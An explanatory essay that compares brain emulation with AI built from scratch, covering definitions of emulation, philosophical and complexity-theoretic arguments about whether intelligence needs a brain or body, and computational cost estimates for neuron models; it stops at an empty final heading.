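# Brain emulation versus AI built from scratch: does human-level intelligence require simulating a brain or a body?

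## What are the two routes to human-level intelligence, and what is in dispute?

Human-level machine intelligence is the ability to do the cognitive work of a capable adult, such as reasoning, planning, learning an unfamiliar subject or writing a program. There are two broad proposals for building it. Brain emulation would copy a biological brain in software. De novo AI, or AI built from scratch, starts from an engineer's design that draws little on any brain, and it learns from data. The language models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are de novo AI.

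In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, described the copying route as scanning the structure of one particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Nobody has yet done this for any animal. According to Carboncopies, a group that works on brain emulation, no validated working model exists even for nervous systems of a few hundred neurons. AI built from scratch is much further along. Schons, a physician who led a 2025 review of the emulation field, writes in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that language models already surpass people at many cognitive tasks.

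That lead does not settle the argument over what intelligence requires. Some people hold that a machine must work by the brain's own mechanisms, others that it must have a body, and others that only a detailed physical simulation will do. Some of the disagreement arises because they mean different things by "intelligence".

### Brains and artificial neural networks

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. When the combined effect of the signals reaching it crosses a threshold, it fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along its output fibre to synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There the spike usually triggers the release of a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. Some synapses have a stronger effect than others. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, puts the human brain at about 86 billion neurons and the mouse's at about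 70 million. A fruit fly has about 140,000, and the millimetre-long worm *C. elegans* has 300.

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. Researchers make one by slicing dead tissue very thin, imaging each slice and tracing the cells from one slice to the next. In a living animal, synapses keep forming, disappearing and changing strength. Neuroscientists call this plasticity, and learning and long-term memory depend on it. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* repeats the short form of Hebb's rule, a well-known rule of plasticity: "Cells that fire together, wire together." Brains also rely on neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine change how whole circuits respond, so the same wiring can behave differently from one hour to the next.

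A connectome alone is therefore not enough to run an emulation. The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* separates two requirements for an emulation: reading out the state of a particular brain (its connections and their strengths), and knowing the rules by which neurons compute and change over time.

An artificial neural network takes its name and rough structure from the brain. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the answer on. The networks in common use do not simulate the brain's electrical spikes or chemistry, and Schons judges that they have very little in common with brain tissue.

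Training sets the network's weights, which start out random. A program feeds the network an example, compares the network's output with the right answer, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. Backpropagation is the method for calculating how much each weight contributed to that error. After a very large number of repetitions, the network gives good answers, although no engineer wrote the rules for producing them.

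A language model is a large network that learns to predict the next word in text, largely from the internet. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. It learns from what millions of people have written, but its design does not copy their brains. It is therefore important to distinguish matching what a brain produces from reproducing how the brain produces it.

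### Emulation and simulation

In everyday use a "simulation" is any computer model of anything. Sandberg and Bostrom gave the word a narrower sense so as to contrast it with emulation. They describe a system by its state x at time t, a rule f that takes the current state and the inputs I to the next state, and a function g that turns the state into an output O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

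Suppose a second system has its own state X, rule F and output function G. It simulates the original if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the original if, in addition, F is the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Every emulation is therefore a simulation, but a simulation may produce matching outputs with a different rule.

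For example, a quartz watch simulates a grandfather clock by showing the same time. A software model of the clock's pendulum, weights and gears emulates it at the level of gears. Both normally give the right time, but only the software model can show what would happen if someone removed a gear from the clock.

The level of description matters because f is always a rule about a chosen description of the system. A model can share the brain's rule at the level of spikes and ignore individual molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom also concede that the strict definition is too demanding for brains. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial difference can grow until the copy and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom propose a weaker standard, which requires the model's errors to stay smaller than the brain's own noise. A copy that meets this standard behaves as the original might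 well have behaved, but it doesn't necessarily predict what the original will do.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the distinction with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there is none. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the model fails because the diary holds far too little information to work out the state of the writer's brain, and many different brains could have written the same pages.

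Even within the field, people don't always follow these definitions. Schons told the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that language models are "in a sense" brain simulators because they replicate aspects of human behaviour, but in *Building Brains on a Computer* he writes that they are not, because their architecture differs from the brain's. In Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, a "simulation" must respond to a poke or a light as the real worm would, and keep doing so over time, which is close to what others want from an emulation. Under the 2008 definition, an ordinary language model simulates human writing in general, but nobody has matched it to any one brain's inputs and starting state.

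The phrase "digital twin" also needs care, because a digital twin of a brain is not necessarily an emulation. *近七千个“数字孪生脑”成功构建* (张, 2026), in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that an international team has built "digital twin brains" of 6,986 people from their scans. Each twin models 90 connected brain regions, and the team tuned it until its simulated scanner signal matched the person's real resting signal as closely as possible. The twins are meant for research on ageing and dementia and may well help it, but they do not represent individual neurons. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and mentions open questions about its feasibility and use. A model can learn to reproduce brain recordings by a different rule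 from the brain's, so training on brain data does not by itself produce an emulation.

What would? Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website edition of their report, set five conditions for a "minimal brain emulation":

- it covers approximately all of the brain's neurons;
- an accurate connectome, down to the synapse, constrains its wiring;
- it includes a diversity of cell types;
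- its units are at least point neurons, meaning model cells with no spatial structure that sum their inputs and fire at a threshold;
- it operates at the timescale of neuronal spiking.

The two editions define "whole" differently. The website requires 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume, while the full-length report requires 90% of neurons. A 2024 model of the fruit fly brain contained, by Schons's figure, just over 127,000 neurons, or about 91% of the fly's 140,000, so it meets the report's threshold but not the website's.

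The website's list also leaves out plasticity and neuromodulation. A model could meet all five conditions with synapses that never change, but it would form no lasting memories, and an adult with that handicap couldn't learn a new job. Schons's stricter list, for what he calls a biologically faithful emulation, adds the growth and pruning of connections, interacting neuromodulatory systems, a virtual body, and compartment models, which divide each neuron into electrically distinct pieces. Zanichelli and colleagues treat the minimal conditions only as an entry requirement, separate from measuring how accurately a model matches its animal.

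### Three requirements and three meanings of success

With these terms in hand, it is possible to state the competing claims about what intelligence requires.

The brain-mechanism claim is that intelligence depends on particular things brains do, such as signalling by spikes or adjusting synapses throughout life. An engineer could meet this requirement by building the mechanism into a new design, without copying anyone's brain.

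The sensorimotor claim is that intelligence depends on experience of sensing and acting through a physical or simulated body. This experience must come in a closed loop, where the system's actions change what it senses next. Much of the claim's philosophical support comes from the symbol grounding problem, which is the problem of explaining how symbols get their meaning. A robot running de novo AI could have the required experience, but a perfect brain emulation with no inputs or outputs could not gain any new experience of this kind.

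The physical-simulation claim is that a computer must reproduce the brain's physical and chemical workings in fine detail, and in some versions the body's as well. People disagree about how much detail is needed, and Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, down to quantum interactions. The physical-simulation claim is much stronger than the brain-mechanism claim, because a person can believe that plasticity is indispensable and still think a short equation captures everything that matters about it.

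The meaning of each claim depends on the goal. The goal may be competence, which is doing what people can do; a human-like mind, which thinks and experiences as people do; or a copy of a particular person.

| | Competence | Human-like mind | Copy of a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain mechanisms | Without them, a machine cannot do an adult's cognitive work | Without them, a machine may do the work but does not think or feel as people do | Without this brain's own wiring and synaptic strengths, the result is somebody else |
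| Sensorimotor experience | A machine that has never sensed and acted will fail at some of the work | A mind that never had a body would be unlike a human one | Without a suitable body, the copy would soon stop being like the original |
| Detailed physical simulation | Simplified models lose abilities | Simplified models lose experience | Simplified models lose memories or traits |

Different evidence is relevant to each column. A single machine that did all of an adult's cognitive work without spikes, a body or simulated chemistry would refute every claim in the competence column. It would not refute the claims about a human-like mind, since their defenders can accept that the machine does the work and still deny that it has such a mind. It would be irrelevant to copying a person, which requires preserving what one brain contains.

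Sandberg and Bostrom's criteria for success make similar distinctions. A "species generic" emulation shows the full human range of behaviour and learning, and a "social role-fit" emulation can perform all the tasks of a job normally done by humans. A "mind emulation" has the same kind of subjective experience as the original. An "individual" emulation keeps most of one brain's memories and skills, while a "personal identity" emulation is a continuation of that person. Sandberg and Bostrom set aside the criteria of job performance, experience and identity as too poorly understood to analyse, and say it is not obvious how these relate to the others.

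Human beings show that a living brain in a living body is sufficient for human-level intelligence, but people often wrongly infer that a brain is necessary. To show that, one would have to rule out every other arrangement. Schons makes the usual comparison with flight, which aeroplanes achieve with jet engines and a metal frame, without feathers or flapping muscles. The comparison proves nothing about minds, but it shows that something can be sufficient without being necessary. The emulation programme doesn't depend on brains being necessary. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that a good enough copy of a brain would work even if nobody understood why, and they list AI among the technologies that might overtake emulation.

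Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, was aware of most of these distinctions by 1950. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed a test in which an interrogator questions hidden players by typed conversation and tries to tell the machine from the human. Turing liked that the test drew a "fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities" of a person. He considered it a strong objection that a machine might think very differently from a human, but replied that we need not worry about this if the machine plays the game well. He was defending competence as the thing to measure, which leaves open what a machine that fails the test might be doing.

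At the end of the paper, Turing considered two ways to begin. One was to start with an abstract activity such as chess. The other was to give a machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which was right and thought people should try both. Neither option involves copying a brain. *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, traces the same choice to a 1948 paper by Turing. In that paper, Turing wrote that building a machine with cameras, microphones and wheels was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but he set the idea aside as too slow and impractical. He recommended starting with a "brain" more or less without a body, working on games, languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics.

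## Is there an argument in principle that only a brain could be intelligent?

Turing's test examines behaviour, meaning everything a machine does, including what it writes. People who argue about machine minds often also care about understanding, which is knowing what one's words mean, and consciousness, which is having experiences such as feeling pain or seeing red. Competence depends only on behaviour, but a human-like mind would also need understanding and, most people would add, consciousness.

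Searle's Chinese room, the best-known argument against machine minds, is about whether machines can understand, not how competent they can be. Penrose, Landgrebe and Smith, and van Rooij and colleagues do argue that there are limits in principle on how machines can behave, but each of their arguments relies on a step that nobody has established.

### Arguments that biology is not essential

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape by following a finite table of rules. An ordinary computer can do anything a Turing machine can, given enough time and memory. According to the physical Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can compute every function that a physical system can compute. Sandberg and Bostrom call this the basis for brain emulation, and the argument is short:

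1. A brain is a physical system that turns signals from the senses into signals to the muscles.
2. A Turing machine can compute any function that a physical system computes.
3. Therefore a Turing machine can compute what a brain does.

The conclusion is about behaviour. Step 2 is a hypothesis about physics rather than a theorem, although no known physical process clearly violates it. Sandberg and Bostrom also warn that the thesis, even if true, does not show that the computation is feasible.

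In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up the right one. An alphabet of 30 characters allows about 10^1477 strings of 1,000 characters, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Block's machine is possible in principle, but nobody could ever build it. Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that the efficiency of a computation therefore matters to philosophy as well as to engineering, including in the debate over machine minds.

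In a 1967 paper, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam observed that humans and octopuses both seem to feel pain, though their nervous systems are very different. If pain were a particular state of the human brain, an octopus could not feel it. Putnam concluded that pain is defined by its role: injury causes it, and it causes distress and attempts to escape. Philosophers call this view functionalism. It rests on multiple realisability, the idea that different physical systems can have the same mental state.

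*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler example, sorting a list. Several different procedures will do this, and a brain, a computer, a system of water pipes or a group of people could carry out any of them.

Multiple realisability is convincing for tasks like sorting, where only the right output matters, but less so for pain. The octopus is evidence that nervous systems can vary, but it is still an animal with neurons, so its pain is weak evidence that silicon could feel pain. Putnam himself later abandoned functionalism. Multiple realisability also does not make intelligence easy to build. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, accepts it and leaves open what an intelligent system might consist of, but proposes 23 separate constraints on general intelligence and argues that larger models alone will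 not satisfy them.

Gradual replacement is an attempt to deal with experience directly. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described a robot surgeon that simulates one thin layer of a patient's brain at a time. The patient switches back and forth between the simulation and the living tissue until satisfied that there is no difference, and the surgeon then removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. The philosopher David Chalmers turned a similar story into an argument in 1995:

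1. A surgeon replaces one neuron with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did, so the neighbouring cells receive the same signals as before.
2. The surgeon repeats this until the whole brain consists of chips. The person's behaviour never changes, including what the person says about their experiences.
3. If the final brain has no experiences, they must either have faded gradually or have vanished when the surgeon replaced one particular neuron.
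4. If they faded, a person who was thinking clearly would insist on seeing bright red while seeing almost nothing. If they vanished all at once, a single neuron would have made the difference between a full mental life and none.
5. Both outcomes are implausible, so the experiences probably remain.

Chalmers's conclusion is about consciousness. He assumes the claim about behaviour, because step 1 supposes a chip that does everything the neuron did. To emulate a brain in practice, researchers would have to find out whether anyone could make such a chip and how much of the neuron's chemistry it would have to reproduce.

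These arguments therefore support only the claim that a sufficiently good copy of a brain, made of some other material, would behave like the original and might have the same experiences. They don't show how much such a copy would cost. They also don't show that intelligence requires one, because Moravec and Chalmers both start with a brain and keep its organisation intact. A language model is organised differently, so the arguments don't settle whether language models think or whether they will be able to do an adult's work.

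### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the American philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a locked room. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows an English rulebook that tells him which characters to send back. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. Searle reasoned as follows:

1. The man in the room does everything a computer does when it runs a program.
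2. The man does not understand Chinese.
3. Therefore running a program is not enough to understand Chinese.

Searle's Chinese room argument is about understanding. He assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so the argument does not imply any limit on how a computer can behave.

The most common objection to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man in the room is only one part of the system. The whole room might understand Chinese even if he does not, just as a Chinese speaker understands the language although no single neuron in her head does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the entire system, and he would still not understand a word. Searle's critics reply that the man would then be running a second mind whose thoughts he could not report. Philosophers still disagree about this after more than forty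 years.

Searle also considered a program that reproduces the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, which is essentially brain emulation. He pictured the man opening and closing valves in a huge network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and argued that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. If Searle is right, emulation has no advantage over AI built from scratch in producing understanding.

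In the same paper he remarked that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched, so nobody should expect simulated thinking to be real thinking. The comparison suits processes whose effects are physical, like rain, but not processes whose product is information. A simulated calculator really adds, and a proof from a simulated mathematician would be a real proof that other people could check. The rainstorm comparison can't show which kind of process understanding is. For competence, however, the calculator is the better comparison, because an adult's cognitive work mostly ends in information, such as a diagnosis, a plan or a piece of software.

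Searle allowed that something other than a brain might understand. He thought that brains understand through their physical "causal powers", and that a different physical system might have equivalent ones. He denied that a program could provide them by itself.

### Gödel's theorem and the quantum brain

Searle was willing to suppose that a computer might reproduce all of a person's outward behaviour. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose denied this in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), so his argument concerns behaviour as well as understanding and consciousness.

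It relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them, so a program can list everything the system proves. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Call that statement G(F). Penrose's argument, in outline, is this:

1. Suppose that some formal system F captures everything a human mathematician can establish.
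2. If F is consistent, G(F) is true but F cannot prove it.
3. The mathematician can see that G(F) is true.
4. The mathematician can therefore establish something that F cannot, which contradicts step 1.

Step 3 is the weak one. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can also prove that conditional statement. To conclude that G(F) is true, the mathematician must know that F is consistent. But F represents all of the mathematician's own reasoning, which nobody has written down or checked, and able mathematicians have sometimes relied on axioms that turned out to be contradictory. Putnam made this objection in 1960 to an earlier version of the argument. Turing had already replied in 1950 that nobody had shown the human intellect to be free of such limits. In discussing language models, *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) similarly argues that if human mathematical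 reasoning is itself a finite, consistent formal system, incompleteness applies to people as much as to machines.

Programs have done research mathematics despite the limits Gödel's theorem places on them. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the paper's algorithm with no human input. Such successes mean that any limit lies beyond the ordinary work of mathematicians, but they cannot refute Penrose, whose argument is about everything mathematicians could ever establish.

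If Penrose is right, the brain must use some physical process that no computer can reproduce. Ordinary quantum mechanics does not provide one, because a conventional computer can simulate a quantum system, though often very slowly. Penrose therefore proposed new physics, in which gravity makes quantum states collapse in a way that no algorithm can predict. Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist at the University of Arizona, suggested that this might happen in microtubules, the tiny protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. In their joint theory, quantum states build up across many microtubules and then collapse together, and each collapse produces a moment of consciousness.

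The main physical objection is decoherence, the rapid loss of quantum states through contact with their surroundings. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that such states in the brain would last between 10^-20 and 10^-13 seconds, whereas neurons work over thousandths or tenths of a second. Hameroff and two colleagues replied in 2002 that Tegmark had modelled the wrong arrangement, and calculated 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds instead. Even their figure is at least ten times shorter than a typical spike. Nobody has shown that microtubules carry out any computation, let alone one that a computer could not reproduce. Even if somebody did, engineers could try to build a device that uses the same physics, so the theory would rule out conventional computers but would not show that only a brain could be intelligent.

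### Systems too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, defend a different limit in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). Their argument also concerns behaviour, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, formed by the brain and the body.
2. Nobody can write mathematical models that predict a complex system of this sort accurately.
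3. A computer can run only what somebody can express as a mathematical model.
4. Therefore no computer can have human-level intelligence.

They use "complex" for systems that constantly take in energy, change their own parts and the interactions between them, and react differently in different contexts. The past of such a system is also a poor sample of its future, so they expect a model trained on past data to fail when circumstances change. The weather, an economy and a brain have most of these properties, whereas a clock is complicated, with many parts, but has none of them.

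Step 2 is plausible if "accurately" means predicting what one particular brain will do over a long period. But an emulation only has to behave as the original might have behaved. Similarly, a weather model can generate a year of realistic weather without being able to forecast the rain on a given day next year.

A bigger problem is the move to step 4, which assumes that a machine can be intelligent only if it contains a model of the human system. Chess programs beat grandmasters without a model of a grandmaster's brain, so competence does not require one. Step 3 is also ambiguous. Every trained network is a mathematical model in the sense that it consists of numbers and operations, but its engineers never had to write equations describing how people speak or reason. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that such a network will fail in unfamiliar situations. That is a reasonable prediction, but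 only tests on unfamiliar problems can confirm it, so the argument is no longer one of principle.

### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

Van Rooij and colleagues avoid many of these difficulties because they accept that cognition is a form of computation. It follows that some algorithm produces human-like behaviour. They claim that nobody could find such an algorithm from data in a feasible amount of time.

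They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has flawless data and can use any learning method, present or future. Each sample from the distribution D pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a human might show in it. A situation is a string of up to n bits. Dr Ingenia must find an algorithm A, with a program no longer than K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those a human might show in situation s. A random guess succeeds at the rate |B_s|/|B|. A only has to beat that rate by a small margin ε(n), which may shrink as the situation's length n grows, though no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Dr Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time. Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately made these requirements weak, so that a proof of difficulty would apply all the more to real engineers.

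They then prove the task intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of n. The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver is given n-bit questions with yes-or-no answers, and is promised that either a short, fast program gets every answer right or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The solver must say which is true. If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, it could be used to solve this puzzle too. One could feed it the questions and answers as if they were situations and human behaviours, then test the resulting program on fresh questions. If the program beat chance, a perfect one must exist. But the puzzle is known to be intractable, so a fast learning method cannot exist.

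That last step depends on *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022), which proved that a puzzle of this type is NP-hard under randomised reductions. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and a fast method for an NP-hard problem would yield fast methods for every problem in NP. The theorem therefore assumes that some problems in NP can't be solved quickly, even by a method that makes random choices. This assumption is slightly stronger than the conjecture that P does not equal NP. Most specialists believe both, though neither has been proved.

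In October 2026, AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI refuted a different assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of simple logical conditions, grows exponentially with the number of variables n. Anthropic's algorithm needs only 2^o(n) steps, so the exponent grows more slowly than n. But the number of steps can still outgrow every fixed power of n, as 2^√n does. The refutation therefore does not establish that P equals NP, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, and the assumption behind van Rooij's theorem has not been refuted.

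The refutation also changes little in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could hold. But the refutation removes one way of strengthening the theorem. NP-hardness and the hypothesis together could have supported an estimate of how steeply the required computation must rise. NP-hardness alone rules out only growth at a fixed power of n, which is a weaker claim than van Rooij and colleagues' prediction that situations of human complexity would require "astronomical" computation.

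The main problem is that the theorem may not apply to human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, notes that the meaning of D changes during the argument. D begins as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The proof shows that every fast learning method fails on some distribution, which computer scientists had long known, but it does not show that all such methods fail on the distribution of human behaviour.

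The same proof would apply to recognising the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, although neural networks have learned to do that. It would even apply to telling bright images from dark ones. Guerzhoy argues that human behaviour, like photographs, has a lot of structure. For example, chess moves follow the rules of chess. Learning methods succeed because they have inductive biases, which are built-in preferences for some patterns over others, and a good bias can make a task easy when a blind search would be hopeless.

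Hirahara's own remarks give another reason for doubt. In the cases he proved hard, ordinary algebra quickly finds a rule that fits the data, but it is hard to decide whether a much shorter program would also fit. Because the rule is linear, it takes only about n bits to write down, so these cases are hard only when the program has to be shorter than a single input. Engineers don't have this restriction, since a language model is vastly larger than any question a user types. Standard assumptions in cryptography imply that other functions are hard to learn even without the size limit, but those functions scramble data as a cipher does, and nobody has shown that human behaviour is like that.

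One might try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can work through a cipher with pen and paper, so some human behaviour is unpredictable to anyone without the key. Guerzhoy answers that the task may become easier if the data include the intermediate steps, and that failing to guess the output of a secret key is not an interesting failure. A successful repair would have to define "human-like" precisely and prove that behaviour fitting that definition is hard to learn. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that such behaviour is easy to learn.

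Experience with language models supports the same conclusion. A random string of letters is almost never a sensible reply to a question, so a model that replied sensibly one time in ten would do far better than chance, and current models do much better than that. Van Rooij and colleagues respond that AI systems seem human-like only in lax tests and that stricter tests reveal large differences. They may be right about the differences, but their formal task requires only a result better than chance. Success at one problem size cannot refute a theorem about how the required computation grows with size, but it does make it unlikely that everyday language is among the hard cases.

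Even a sound version of the theorem would be narrow. It concerns imitating people, but a machine might do an adult's work by methods no human would use. It also concerns learning from samples of behaviour, whereas a brain scan provides information about internal structure, so the theorem would not rule out emulation. If anything, it would be a reason to prefer copying a brain to training a network.

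### Biological naturalism

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, makes a more recent case for biology in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). Searle used "biological naturalism" for his own position, and Seth uses it for the view that consciousness depends on being alive. A brain keeps a body alive by continually predicting and regulating its heartbeat, temperature and blood chemistry, and Seth thinks that emotion and the sense of being a self grow out of this regulation. The process extends down to individual cells, which use energy to maintain and rebuild themselves. A computer does nothing comparable, and simulating metabolism doesn't keep anything alive.

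Seth's view also provides an answer to Chalmers. A chip that did everything a neuron does might have to reproduce its metabolism too, and to do that it might have to be a living cell. If so, the first step of the replacement argument is impossible.

The evidence for biological naturalism is indirect. Everything we confidently consider conscious is alive, but it also has a nervous system that processes a great deal of information, so we cannot tell from these cases which of the two matters. Seth presents the view as plausible rather than proven.

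This claim is about consciousness, which Seth explicitly separates from intelligence. It would limit what a machine could do only if some cognitive work were impossible without conscious experience, and nobody has identified any such work. People do a good deal without awareness. For example, some patients with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can point to objects there much more accurately than by guessing. Some scientists think consciousness helps people combine information or deal with new situations, but a machine might do the same things in another way.

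Seth could therefore be right even if a machine without any experience matched a capable adult at every cognitive task. A brain emulation on a conventional computer might likewise do the original person's job and describe pains and pleasures convincingly without feeling any.

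## How much of the brain's physical detail would a working copy need?

To make the replacement chip in Chalmers's argument, or equivalent software, engineers would have to know which parts of a neuron affect its signals and which they can leave out.

Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has scale separation, which means that its large-scale behaviour does not depend on the exact details of much smaller events. Computers have this property because small variations in a current do not turn a 0 into a 1, so a programmer can emulate an old games console by reproducing its logic operations without modelling the currents in its circuits. In turbulent water, which lacks scale separation, tiny eddies affect large ones, so nobody can predict the flow without modelling both. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation would be infeasible if the brain had no scale separation at any level.

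Some evidence suggests that a working copy would need more detail than the average activity of large groups of neurons. Experimenters have influenced rats' decisions about what they feel by stimulating a single neuron, an effect that a model of group averages would miss. The experiment does not show how much of the neuron's interior matters.

Sandberg and Bostrom polled the specialists at a 2007 workshop in Oxford. Most expected an emulation to need something between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks chemical concentrations inside each cell. Two were more optimistic about using less detail, and two thought that the states or positions of proteins might matter, at least at first. The table gives Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates for a human brain running at normal speed. Computing speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a computer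 performs per second.

| Level of detail | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 |
| Spiking network | Each neuron's spikes and each synapse's state | 8,000 | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | Also voltages and currents in each part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | Also concentrations of small molecules | 10^6 | 10^25 |
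| Proteome | Also proteins and gene activity | 10^7 | 10^26 |
| Protein complexes | Also the states of assembled proteins | 10^8 | 10^27 |
| Location of complexes | Also where they are in the cell | 10^9 | 10^30 |
| Single molecules | The position and motion of every molecule | 3×10^14 | 10^43 |

These are rough guesses, and one contains an error. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) noticed that Sandberg and Bostrom's inputs for the spiking network do not give their published answer. They assumed 10^15 connections, 10 operations per update and 1,000 updates per second, which multiply to 10^19 operations per second.

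### Point neurons and ion channels

The simplest spiking model in common use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a point neuron with one changing quantity, the voltage V across the cell's membrane:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I(t)

If V reaches the threshold V_th, the neuron fires and V returns to V_reset.

I(t) is the current that arrives through the synapses, and R is the membrane's electrical resistance. The term R·I(t) raises or lowers the voltage V. The leak term, −(V − V_rest), pulls the voltage back towards its resting value, V_rest, at a speed set by the time constant τ.

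Suppose τ is 20 milliseconds, the neuron rests and resets at −70 millivolts, and its threshold is −50. A steady input with R·I = 15 millivolts raises the voltage towards −55, so the neuron never fires. With R·I = 25 millivolts, the voltage rises towards −45 and crosses the threshold after about 32 milliseconds. The neuron then resets and repeats the cycle, firing about 31 times per second.

A computer solves the equation in small steps, each taking about five arithmetic operations. Like a real neuron, the model adds up inputs whose effects gradually fade, and it fires. It omits the neuron's shape and the mechanism that produces the spike, so the modeller adds the spike as a rule.

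The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which two British physiologists published in 1952 after experiments on a giant nerve fibre of the squid, includes that mechanism. A neuron's membrane contains ion channels, proteins that open and close to let charged atoms through. The model has a separate current for sodium, for potassium and for a general leak:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na·m³h·(V − E_Na) − g_K·n⁴·(V − E_K) − g_L·(V − E_L)

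C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. Each g is the maximum conductance of one type of channel, and each E is the voltage at which current through that type stops. The numbers m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels are open. Each follows its own equation, which depends on V. A rise in voltage opens sodium channels, which raises the voltage further. Then the sodium channels shut, the potassium channels open and the voltage falls. The equations therefore produce the spike without a separate rule for it. Calculating one spike on a hand-cranked calculator once took eight hours.

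In a 2004 comparison that Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich counted how many operations each model needed to simulate one millisecond of a neuron's activity, and how many known features of real neurons' firing, such as bursts, it could reproduce. The Hodgkin-Huxley model needed 1,200 operations and reproduced 19 features, while the integrate-and-fire model needed 5 operations and reproduced 3 features. Izhikevich's own two-variable model reproduced 21 features with only 13 operations.

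More physical detail therefore does not always produce more realistic spikes. But Izhikevich's variables do not correspond to particular channels, so his model, unlike the Hodgkin-Huxley model, cannot predict what happens when a drug blocks the potassium channels. It may also save less computation than it appears to. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, running it with high accuracy can take hundreds or thousands of operations per millisecond.

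For the 86 billion neurons of a human brain, the two ends of the comparison give:

- integrate-and-fire: 86×10^9 neurons × 5 operations × 1,000 milliseconds ≈ 4×10^14 FLOP/s;
- Hodgkin-Huxley: 86×10^9 neurons × 1,200 operations × 1,000 milliseconds ≈ 10^17 FLOP/s.

El Capitan, an American supercomputer, can perform about 1.7×10^18 FLOP/s, which is enough for either total. But both totals treat every neuron as a single point and leave out the synapses.

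### Branches and synapses

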